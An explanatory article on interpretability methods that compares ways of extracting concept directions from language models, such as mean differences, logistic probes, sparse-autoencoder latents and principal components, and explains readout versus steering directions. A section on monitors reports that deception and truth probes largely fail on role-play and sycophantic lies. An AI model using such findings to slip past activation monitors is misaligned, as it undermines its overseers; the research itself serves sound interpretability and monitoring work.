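# How to decide whether two extracted directions represent the same concept

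## Extracted directions and the ways to obtain them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes the next word from them. Some of these numbers vary with concepts people can name, such as whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to refuse a request. To locate such a concept, researchers extract a vector, which marks a direction in the space of those numbers, and name it after the concept. They use several extraction methods, which often return different vectors under the same name.

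In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) computed two "truthfulness" vectors from the same data. They wrote 50 pairs of prompts contrasting high and low truthfulness, ran them through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and took the internal states at its middle layer. One vector was the difference between the average states of the two sets of prompts, and the other was the axis along which the states varied most. Their cosine similarity was 0.08, which means they were nearly perpendicular (1 is the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). Yet adding either vector to the model's internal state while it wrote produced texts that an automatic classifier rated about equally truthful. The standardised difference was 0.11, and values under 0.2 conventionally count as negligible.

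Venkatesh and Kurapath steered the same model with two sentiment vectors and got matching texts, even though the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine was −0.54). They conclude that many different vectors have the same effect. Another explanation is that neither vector may have affected the text much.

### Activations and linear representations

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. As the computation passes from layer to layer, each layer adds something to that vector. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, write the step for one token as

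$$r_\ell = r_{\ell-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell ,$$

where $r_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_{\ell,h}$ is the contribution of attention head $h$ (attention heads bring in information from other tokens), and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of a small feed-forward network. The running sum $r_\ell$ is the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one token is an activation, written $x$ below. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, it consists of 2,304 numbers, and there are 26 layers. The choice of layer and token is part of every extraction, and two vectors from different layers are a poor basis for any comparison.

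The linear representation hypothesis is that a model encodes human-interpretable concepts as directions in its activation space. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two uses of such a direction. Probing takes the dot product of an activation with the vector and uses the result to score how strongly the concept is present. Steering adds the vector to the activation to push the model's output toward the concept. The hypothesis suggests that one vector should do both, though it does not strictly require this.

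Some concepts do not fit a single direction well. Days of the week tend to lie on a circle, which no single direction can describe, and a category such as "animals" has many members and no natural opposite. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested ten methods on such concepts and found that steering with flat regions of several dimensions, shifted away from the origin, was more reliable than steering with single directions. They acknowledge that one direction is often enough to steer a yes-or-no concept such as refusal.

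The same concept can give different directions when it is contrasted with different opposites, so Scherbakov and colleagues treat a concept and its opposite together as one unit. For example, contrasting "honest" with "deceptive" could give a different direction than contrasting "honest" with "tactful".

### Four extraction methods

Sentiment will serve as a running example. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with two positive or two negative words and recorded the activation at the adjective.

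The simplest method is the difference of means. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples,

$$v = \mu^+ - \mu^- = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i \in +} x_i - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i \in -} x_i .$$

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average activation on positive ones. It requires a label for each example but no training. The resulting vector includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. For example, if the concept is sentiment and the positive reviews are also longer, the vector will reflect length as well. The usual way to prevent this is to use matched pairs of examples that differ only in the concept.

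To test how well such a vector detects its concept, researchers score new examples with the dot product $v \cdot x$ and compute the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the vector's length doesn't affect it and researchers don't need to choose a threshold.

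Extracting a direction with a good AUROC takes far fewer examples than extracting a stable one. Scherbakov and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts and extracted difference-of-means vectors from samples of various sizes. With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC on unseen stories was between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model, but two vectors from separate samples of that size had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and with two halves of the full set it exceeded 0.99. So a cosine of 0.4 between two "honesty" vectors may only reflect too few examples.

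A linear probe starts from the same labels and solves a different problem. In its common form, logistic regression, it assigns each activation a probability of being positive,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}} ,$$

and training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The extracted direction is $w$, which stands at right angles to the boundary between the classes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast with the difference of means compactly: one vector depends only on the two class centres, the other on how well it classifies all the training activations. The weights also cancel scatter that gets in the way of classification. For that reason Mehrafarin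 and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used a probe to check that two classes of activation differed, but built their steering vectors from the class means.

The penalty $\lambda$ and the scaling of the coordinates can both change $w$ even when the data stay the same. A model has thousands of dimensions, often more than a study has examples, so many different boundaries separate the classes perfectly. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the weights then approach the direction with the widest margin between the classes (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Scaling matters because many studies fit the probe on rescaled coordinates. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, follow the common practice of rescaling every coordinate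 to mean 0 and variance 1 before fitting the probe. In the original units, the weight on coordinate $j$ is then $w_j / s_j$, where $s_j$ is that coordinate's standard deviation. Without this division, the cosine between the stored weights and an ordinary difference of means compares vectors in two different coordinate systems.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels for its training. It is a separate network that rebuilds activations out of a large dictionary of units, the latents, of which only a few may be active at once:

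$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on active latents. Each latent $j$ has two vectors. The encoder vector, row $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, determines when the latent becomes active. The decoder vector, column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is what an active latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. The two vectors need not be equal, so a report of "the cosine with an SAE latent" is incomplete unless it specifies which vector was used.

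Most work uses the decoder vector, as Su and colleagues and Appapogu and colleagues do. Researchers still use labels to choose the latents. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took how often each latent was active on harmful requests that the model refused and subtracted how often it was active on harmless requests that the model answered. They kept the ten latents with the largest difference and averaged their decoder vectors. Their "SAE direction" for refusal is thus an average of vectors that were learned without labels but selected using them. With a dictionary of a different size, the concept might spread over more or fewer latents.

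Contrastive prompting produces examples, so it can be combined with the other methods. Bajwa and Poesio took 306 true statements, attributed each to an assistant, and cut off the last five words so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The instructions introduced an honest AI assistant in one copy and a deceptive one in the other. They recorded activations only on the words of the statement, which are identical in both copies, because the instructions would have revealed the label. Since the label records which instruction was given, a vector from such data may track deception or something narrower, such as having been told to play a deceiver, and the training data alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

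Representation engineering, an approach that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces such pairs to one vector with principal component analysis, which finds the axis of greatest variation in a set of points. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe the recipe. Take the difference $d_i = x_i^+ - x_i^-$ for every pair, subtract the average difference $\bar{d}$, and find

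$$v = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \sum_i \big(u \cdot (d_i - \bar{d})\big)^2 .$$

The sign of the resulting direction is arbitrary, so a majority vote over labelled examples determines which end means "more of the concept". If every difference runs from negative to positive, $\bar{d}$ is exactly the difference of means, and subtracting it removes the shift that all pairs share, leaving only the variation among pairs. Shuffling the order within each pair keeps the shared shift in the data, because the average difference is then close to zero.

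Ribeiro and colleagues describe a different risk for each of the two formulas. The principal component keeps only the largest source of variation, so it misses the concept if length or formatting varies more. The difference of means mixes the concept with whatever else differs between the two sets of examples.

Researchers also train a vector directly so that adding it produces the desired output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) built vectors from the rows of the model's output matrix that favour chosen words, without using any activations. How well such vectors agree varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares probes with mean differences for honesty, and *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors meant to change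 how faithful a model's written reasoning is.

| Concept and model | Vectors compared | Cosine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 small | Difference of means, logistic regression | 0.99 | Tigges and colleagues |
| Sentiment, GPT-2 small | Difference of means, principal component | 0.95 | Tigges and colleagues |
| Honesty, Llama | Difference of means, logistic regression | 0.94 | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* |
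| Honesty, Qwen | Difference of means, logistic regression | 0.80 | *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* |
| Faithful reasoning, Gemma-3 12B | Two differences of means, from different data | 0.80 | *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* |
| Faithful reasoning, Qwen-3.5 9B | Two differences of means, from different data | −0.01 | *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* |
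| Invented or real names, Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means, output-matrix rows | 0.11 | Galeone and colleagues |
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1 8B | Difference of means, principal component | 0.08 | Venkatesh and Kurapath |

The method's name is a poor guide to whether two directions will be similar. A principal component nearly coincides with the difference of means in one row and is almost perpendicular to it in another. This difference probably comes from the data. In the film template, hardly anything varies except the sentiment, so the largest source of variation is the concept itself. In one model, applying the same formula to two sets of contrasting examples meant for the same purpose gave unrelated vectors.

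### Steering and ablation

Steering replaces an activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha v ,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and lets the model continue from there. Tigges and colleagues began a review with "I really enjoyed the movie, in fact I loved it" and added larger and larger negative multiples of the sentiment vector at the first layer. The continuations became steadily more negative and stayed readable.

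Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With $\hat{v}$ as the vector scaled to length 1,

$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v} .$$

If $\hat{v} = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $x = (5,\ 10)$, their dot product is 11, so ablation subtracts $(6.6,\ 8.8)$ from $x$ and leaves $(-1.6,\ 1.2)$, whose dot product with $\hat{v}$ is zero. The model can no longer use that direction, but everything perpendicular to it is unchanged. On film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at telling positive from negative. Ablating it only at commas removed 36%, which suggests that the model summarizes a clause's sentiment at its punctuation.

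Steering shows that adding more of a vector is enough to change the output, though the strengths used may never occur in ordinary text. Ablation shows that the model was relying on the direction for the inputs tested.

### Four meanings of "the same direction"

When someone writes that two methods found the same direction, they may be making any of four claims.

Saying that two extracted directions represent the same concept may mean that they are the same vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely they align, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so even a small cosine can be larger than expected by chance.

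Saying that two directions represent the same concept may mean that they score data similarly, so that $v_1 \cdot x$ and $v_2 \cdot x$ rise and fall together over some set of texts. Equal AUROCs are weaker evidence of this than they might seem. The two vectors that Galeone and colleagues built to detect invented names both had an AUROC of about 1, but the cosine between them was 0.11. Both vectors nearly always scored invented names above real ones, but they could still order the names within each group differently.

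Saying that two directions represent the same concept may mean that they have the same effect, so they change the output in the same way when added or ablated. It may instead mean that both directions represent the same variable, a quantity that the model computes and later layers depend on.

In a model with just two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the two numbers are equal in every text of some dataset. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have a cosine of 0, but both give each text the same score. If the later layers use only $x_1$, adding $(1, 0)$ changes the output and adding $(0, 1)$ does nothing. If the later layers instead use the sum $x_1 + x_2$, adding either vector has the same effect, even though the scores differ on texts where the two numbers vary independently. In that case, $x_1$ might represent danger in a request and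 $x_2$ missing information, which are separate variables that both make a refusal more likely.

Joad and colleagues extracted eleven directions from different kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to harmful requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Steering along any of them made the model refuse more, and for a given rise in refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones rose by about the same amount whichever direction was used. This shows that the directions have similar effects on the refusal rate, but not whether the model has one refusal variable or several that feed a common decision.

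Evidence about variables calls for a more careful intervention. An interchange intervention takes a second input with activation $x_s$ and copies over only the part along the direction:

$$x' = x + \big((x_s - x)\cdot \hat{v}\big)\,\hat{v} .$$

If $\hat{v}$ carries the sentiment variable, replacing a positive review's component along $\hat{v}$ with that of a negative review should make the model classify the review as negative. Tigges and colleagues tried this in Pythia-1.4b, a small open model. On the film template, swapping along the difference-of-means vector flipped the prediction in 82% of cases, and swapping along the logistic-regression vector flipped it in 86%. A direction trained to make such swaps work flipped it in every case. On Treebank reviews, the figures fell to 17%, 17% and 54%, respectively. In GPT-2 small, the same three methods gave vectors with cosines of 0.87 or more,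 which Tigges and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the vectors were noisy approximations to one direction. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but vectors from methods that agree closely by cosine can differ widely in how often swapping along them flips the prediction.

If two vectors at the same layer and token are identical, all four claims hold. Any of the other three can hold when the vectors differ, and much confusion in this literature comes from testing one claim and reporting another.

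### Monitors and replications

The distinction is useful in monitoring. A probe on a model's activations takes far less compute to run than a second model that reads every conversation, so developers would like to use probes to watch for deception. Suppose one team builds a deception monitor from a difference of means, and another team reports a deception direction from a logistic regression. Developers would then need to know whether the monitor also detects what the second team's direction detects.

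Bajwa and Poesio tested five deception probes on the same model. The probes differed in their formula and in how they combined tokens. On held-out examples of the same kind as the training data, three of the five had an AUROC of 1.000 and the weakest had 0.948. On role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.71. Agreement between the probes on one dataset was therefore almost no guide to their agreement on the next. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest role-play answers, the best probe caught about 8% of the deceptive ones, and the difference-of-means probe that combined tokens in the same way caught under 2%, so neither would have been a usable monitor in this setting.

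The choice of examples can make two extracted directions differ more than the choice of formula does. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five types of true and false statements, including facts, logic and fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four types. But the probes did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, where the model replaces its own answer with the one the user prefers. Their AUROC was about 0.55, so a "truth" monitor built on them would have missed these lies.

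The same ambiguity arises when deciding whether two papers confirm each other. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for correct answers, trained on different tasks, mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, and concludes that truthfulness is not represented universally. Ying and colleagues reject that inference. Their probes also transferred poorly between domains, but a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one, including sycophantic lies. Both results can hold for the same model, because separately trained vectors can differ even when one vector works across all the domains.

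## Directions for reading a concept and directions for changing it

Two vectors for one concept can differ because they serve different purposes. A readout direction, such as the weights of a linear probe, is a vector whose dot product with an activation scores how far the concept is present. A displacement direction, such as a difference of means, is a vector along which activations move when the concept changes, or one that researchers add to change the model's behaviour. Even when both come from the same examples and concern the same variable, they usually point in different directions. How much they differ depends on how the rest of the activation varies, which may have nothing to do with the concept.

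### The best readout

Let the means of two classes differ by $\Delta\mu$, and let the activations scatter around both means with the same covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that holds the variance of every coordinate and the covariance of every pair. Scoring activations with $w$ puts the average scores of the classes $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ apart and gives the scores within each class a variance of $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good readout makes the separation large relative to the scatter, so it maximises

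$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w} .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(w^\top \Sigma w)\,\Delta\mu = (w \cdot \Delta\mu)\,\Sigma w .$$

Both brackets are plain numbers, so $\Sigma w$ must be a multiple of $\Delta\mu$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu .$$

This vector is the Fisher discriminant. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, as Sadeghi and Becker note, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression approaches the same direction with enough data. The discriminant is parallel to $\Delta\mu$ if the scatter is equally wide in all directions, but in language models the scatter is wider in some directions than in others.

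Take an activation with two coordinates and

$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.225 \\ 0.225 & 0.0625 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The concept shifts only the first coordinate. The second has the same average in both classes, so on its own it's useless for telling them apart. But within each class the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9. Perhaps the second coordinate tracks the length of the text, and length also leaks into the first. A probe can then use the second coordinate to subtract the leak:

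$$\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.011875}\begin{pmatrix} 0.0625 \\ -0.225 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The readout puts most of its weight on the coordinate that doesn't change with the concept. Its cosine with $\Delta\mu$ is $0.25/\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0.9^2} = 0.27$. If the classes are Gaussian, scoring with $\Delta\mu$ gives an AUROC of 0.76 and scoring with the discriminant gives 0.95.

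The two methods' vectors differ only by a correction for text length. They represent the same concept, although the cosine alone might suggest two.

The same vector is an odd choice for steering. A step of length 1 along it moves the first coordinate by 0.27 and the second by −0.96, almost four times the second coordinate's standard deviation within a class. The result is a kind of activation that the model hardly ever produces without steering.

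### Converting a readout into a displacement

Multiplying the discriminant by $\Sigma$ gives back $\Delta\mu$, by construction. Haufe and colleagues published a more useful version in 2014, in a paper on brain imaging, which Sadeghi and Becker apply to language models. It uses the covariance of all the activations together, which requires no labels. If $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, this total covariance is $\Sigma_x = \Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$, and

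$$\Sigma_x w = \big(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta\mu\big)\,\Delta\mu .$$

The bracket is a positive number, so the covariance times the readout, $\Sigma_x w$, points in exactly the same direction as the mean difference. In this literature, $w$ is called a filter and $\Sigma_x w$ is called its activation pattern.

Mehrafarin and Konstas checked this on real probes. They let two models reason step by step, copied internal states from that reasoning into a run that had to answer at once, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then trained 150 probes to predict this outcome from the copied state alone, one for each of 25 tasks at each of three layers in both models. The average AUROC was about 0.8. The median cosine between a probe's activation pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was only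 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. So a cosine of about 0.25 between a probe's weights and a mean difference is ordinary, even when both come from the same examples.

The probe weights were also less stable than the mean difference. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained every probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine between the two least similar versions of each probe was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the mean difference. A second team that repeated the study on new questions could therefore get a noticeably different probe just because the questions changed.

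The 0.99 is less informative than it looks, because logistic regression nearly guarantees it. Training stops when the derivative of the loss is zero. With $n$ examples, average activation $\bar{x}$, predicted probabilities $p_i$ and penalty $\lambda$, that condition is

$$n\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu = \sum_i p_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}) + 2\lambda w .$$

The sum on the right measures how the activations vary with the probe's predictions. Those predictions rise with $w \cdot x$, so the sum points roughly along $\Sigma_x w$. With a small penalty, the pattern must therefore lie close to $\Delta\mu$ on the probe's training data, which is where Mehrafarin and Konstas measured it.

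The equation also helps explain why some studies find probes and mean differences almost parallel. A very large penalty shrinks the weights until every prediction is close to $\pi$, so the sum vanishes and $w$ points along $\Delta\mu$. A cosine of 0.94 or 0.99 between a probe and a mean difference may therefore reflect only a heavy penalty.

An objection to the conversion also comes from brain imaging. In *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction*, Mauri, Cerri and colleagues (2023) predict a person's age from a brain scan. They use the same pair of vectors, one describing how the scan changes with age and one for predicting age. They warn that the conversion gives the same pattern for any accurate predictor, whichever parts of the image it uses.

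They are right. In the earlier model with two numbers that are equal in every text, converting with the covariance turns both readouts, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, into a multiple of $(1, 1)$. If the later layers use only the first number, we can't tell from the converted vectors which readout matches what those layers use. When two accurate probes for the same label agree after conversion, their agreement is therefore almost no evidence of anything.

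Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, prefer the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ for finding how activations change with a concept, but only if the change follows a fixed direction and other factors are controlled. If the classes also differ in length, $\Delta\mu$ will include that difference, and no covariance matrix can remove it. When Fel and colleagues trained image classifiers to ignore the background behind a bird, mean differences worked better than the probes they tried.

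Two readouts can disagree with each other as well. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave Llama-3.1-8B system instructions that contradicted the user's, and looked for the direction that predicts which side the model will follow. They extracted it in three ways from the same kind of data and averaged the absolute cosines over layers:

| Vectors compared | Kinds | Mean absolute cosine |
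|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, discriminant | Displacement, readout | 0.022 |
| Mean difference, logistic regression | Displacement, readout | 0.069 |
| Discriminant, logistic regression | Readout, readout | 0.296 |

The two readouts agree best, as expected, but 0.296 is still low for two estimates of the same vector. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added almost nothing to the covariance before inverting it, so the discriminant depends heavily on directions in which the activations barely vary, which are the hardest to estimate. The three vectors define three different boundaries, although the paper describes them as different normals to one separating plane, which can have only one normal direction. Their best balanced accuracies also differ, at 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the discriminant.

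### What happens when the coordinates change

There is a more basic reason not to take the cosine between a readout and a displacement at face value. Describe every activation in new coordinates, $\tilde{x} = Ax$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. A displacement is a difference between two activations, so it changes as they do:

$$\tilde{v} = Av .$$

A readout has to go on giving every text the same score. This requires $\tilde{w} \cdot Ax = w \cdot x$ for all $x$, which means

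$$\tilde{w} = A^{-\top} w ,$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse. The dot product of a readout with a displacement survives the change, because

$$\tilde{w} \cdot \tilde{v} = w^\top A^{-1} A v = w \cdot v .$$

The dot product of the reading direction with $v$ is how much the score changes when the activation moves along $v$, so it doesn't depend on the choice of units. The units do affect the lengths of the two vectors, and therefore their cosine.

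In the example above, suppose we measure the second coordinate in units of its own standard deviation, which multiplies it by 4. The displacement stays at $(1, 0)$, but the readout becomes $(0.25, -0.225)$. Their dot product is still 0.25, so the cosine keeps its sign, but it rises from 0.27 to 0.74. With $A = \Sigma^{-1/2}$, which makes the scatter equally wide in all directions, both vectors become $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\mu$ and the cosine is exactly 1.

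A change of coordinates $A$ can also change the cosine between two displacements or two readouts, but not whether they are parallel. If $v_2$ is a multiple of $v_1$, then $Av_2$ is the same multiple of $Av_1$. Whether two vectors of the same kind are equal therefore doesn't depend on the coordinate system, whereas a readout and a displacement can be equal in one system and different in another.

A model's activations have coordinates of their own to some extent. Normalisation layers rescale each activation by its overall size, so an arbitrary stretch of the residual stream would change what the network computes. Rotations don't affect the comparison, since a rotation has $A^{-\top} = A$ and preserves every cosine. But a readout and a displacement for the same variable would have to line up only if the scatter were equally wide in all directions, and nothing about the model's own coordinates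 guarantees that. Park and colleagues proposed a "causal inner product" in 2024 to relate the two kinds of vector, which would be unnecessary if the ordinary dot product already did so.

Rescaling is common in practice. To return to the original units, one divides a probe's weights by each coordinate's standard deviation $s_j$, but multiplies a mean difference from the same rescaled data by $s_j$. Applying the same rule to both vectors makes one of them wrong by a factor of $s_j^2$ in each coordinate.

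Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has both kinds of direction. Its encoder vector is a readout, and its decoder vector is a displacement. The two should be expected to differ when the decoder vectors of different latents are not perpendicular. Suppose two latents have the decoder vectors $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and an activation is $x = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2$. To recover $f_1$ without interference from $f_2$, the first latent's encoder vector must be perpendicular to $d_2$ and have a dot product of 1 with $d_1$, which gives $e_1 = (1, -0.75)$. The cosine between $e_1$ and $d_1$ is 0.8, even though both vectors belong to the same latent and $e_1$ recovers $f_1$ exactly.

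It therefore makes sense to compare mean differences with decoder vectors, and probes with encoder vectors. Joad and colleagues computed their SAE direction for refusal by averaging decoder vectors, so comparing it with mean differences is fair. A low cosine between a probe and a decoder vector would have been hard to interpret.

Ablation uses the same vector to read the activation and then to change it. In the two-coordinate example, ablating the mean difference removes the first coordinate and leaves no difference between the classes. Ablating the discriminant leaves a mean difference of length 0.96 and an AUROC of 0.75, so a new probe would still detect much of the concept. If ablating a probe's weight vector doesn't change a model's behavior, that may be because the concept is still present in the activations.

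### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

The algebra doesn't settle which vector steers better. If the later layers scored activations with exactly the discriminant, then a step along the discriminant would change that score more than a step of equal length in any other direction, including $\Delta\mu$. What the later layers respond to is an empirical matter, and Sadeghi and Becker designed an experiment around it. They built a continuous family of directions,

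$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu}{\lVert (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu \rVert} .$$

For very large $\lambda$, this direction is the mean difference scaled to length 1. As $\lambda$ falls, the correction for scatter grows and the direction turns toward the discriminant. It never reaches the discriminant, because a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate, and tried 13 values between $0.001\tau$ and $1000\tau$, as well as $\Delta\mu$ itself. In the two-coordinate example, $\lambda = \tau$ gives a cosine of 0.94 with $\Delta\mu$. In the real models, the cosine at the probe end of the range was 0.25 to 0.46.

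Sadeghi and Becker used one layer, a little before the middle, in each of three models: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Their concepts were truthfulness, from the question set TruthfulQA, and sentiment, from Yelp reviews. For each direction, they measured its AUROC on new examples and the effect of adding it to the activations. For truthfulness, the effect was the change in how much more likely the true answer was than the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of a positive rather than a negative word after "Overall, the experience was".

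A comparison of this kind can easily go wrong over strength, because a vector that disturbs the model more will often change the target behaviour more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore fixed the side effect. On 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia they computed

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{s \in N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,p_v(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

where $N$ is the set of sentences, and $p_0$ and $p_v$ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when steering changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. They then compared the effects of all directions at the same small $K$. This doesn't guarantee that the directions are equally disruptive on the task itself, but it does stop a direction from winning by brute force on ordinary text.

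In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was different from the best direction for steering. Detection peaked near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest with $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. The most extreme case was Gemma's mean difference for truthfulness, which had an AUROC of 0.596, barely above guessing, but still worked for steering.

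A sweep over ten depths in each model gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best readouts did, though in four of these the two ranges overlapped. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where adding the mean difference did not make the model more truthful. In the main runs, changing the limit on side effects to between a quarter and four times its value never moved the best steering direction below $3\tau$.

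The exact optimum for steering was much less stable. In the main runs, the probes took whole answers or reviews as input, while the steering prompts had a different form, so Sadeghi and Becker repeated everything with closely matched texts. The table gives each steering effect as a multiple of the mean difference's effect. "Best direction" is the one that did best on half of the new examples, and its score comes from the other half.

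| Concept and model | $\lambda = \tau$, main texts | $\lambda = \tau$, matched texts | Best direction, main texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
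| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

With the main texts, a compromise between readout and displacement appeared to steer sentiment best, by 27 to 56%. With matched texts, that gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. Gemma's ratio of 1.87 is high mostly because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the mean difference, the denominator, by two thirds. For truthfulness, a compromise beat the mean difference at some layers but not at others. The compromise also beat the mean difference in LLaMA and Qwen when Sadeghi and Becker rotated activations toward the direction instead of adding it, but their rotation acted more strongly on the task texts than on the neutral ones, which favoured the compromise.

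They also predicted the steering curves by making the crude assumption that behaviour responds only to the part of the push along $\Delta\mu$. The predicted and measured curves had correlations between 0.91 and 1.00. On this account, a readout steers weakly because little of it points along $\Delta\mu$, and the budget allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard to compensate. If this is right, the later layers respond to the change that the concept makes and are mostly unaffected by the probe's corrections for everything else. But the assumption failed for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where intermediate directions steered better than predicted, so some of the push perpendicular to $\Delta\mu$ also mattered.

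Probes can still be used for steering. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained four logistic regression probes, each on one kind of conflict, such as JSON against plain text, and steered with their average. The share of coherent answers that followed the system's instruction rose from 13% to 53%. Steering with the discriminant, which separated the classes best, raised it only to 16%. Averaging may have helped because each probe corrects for the scatter in its own kind of conflict, and averaging partly cancels those corrections while keeping what the probes have in common. The comparison covered only probes and the discriminant, so it doesn't show whether a mean difference would have done better or worse.

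### Carrying directions from one model to another

The two rules for changing coordinates make a prediction that Sadeghi and Becker could test. The activations of two models have different dimensions and no common axes, so they fitted a linear map from each model to each other model on neutral text:

$$x_B \approx M_{A \to B}\,x_A + b .$$

A displacement in model A goes forward through this map and becomes $M_{A \to B}\,v$. A readout can't take the same route. To score an activation from model B with a readout from A, one first maps the activation back into A:

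$$w \cdot x_A \approx w \cdot (M_{B \to A}\,x_B + b') = (M_{B \to A}^\top w) \cdot x_B + \text{constant} .$$

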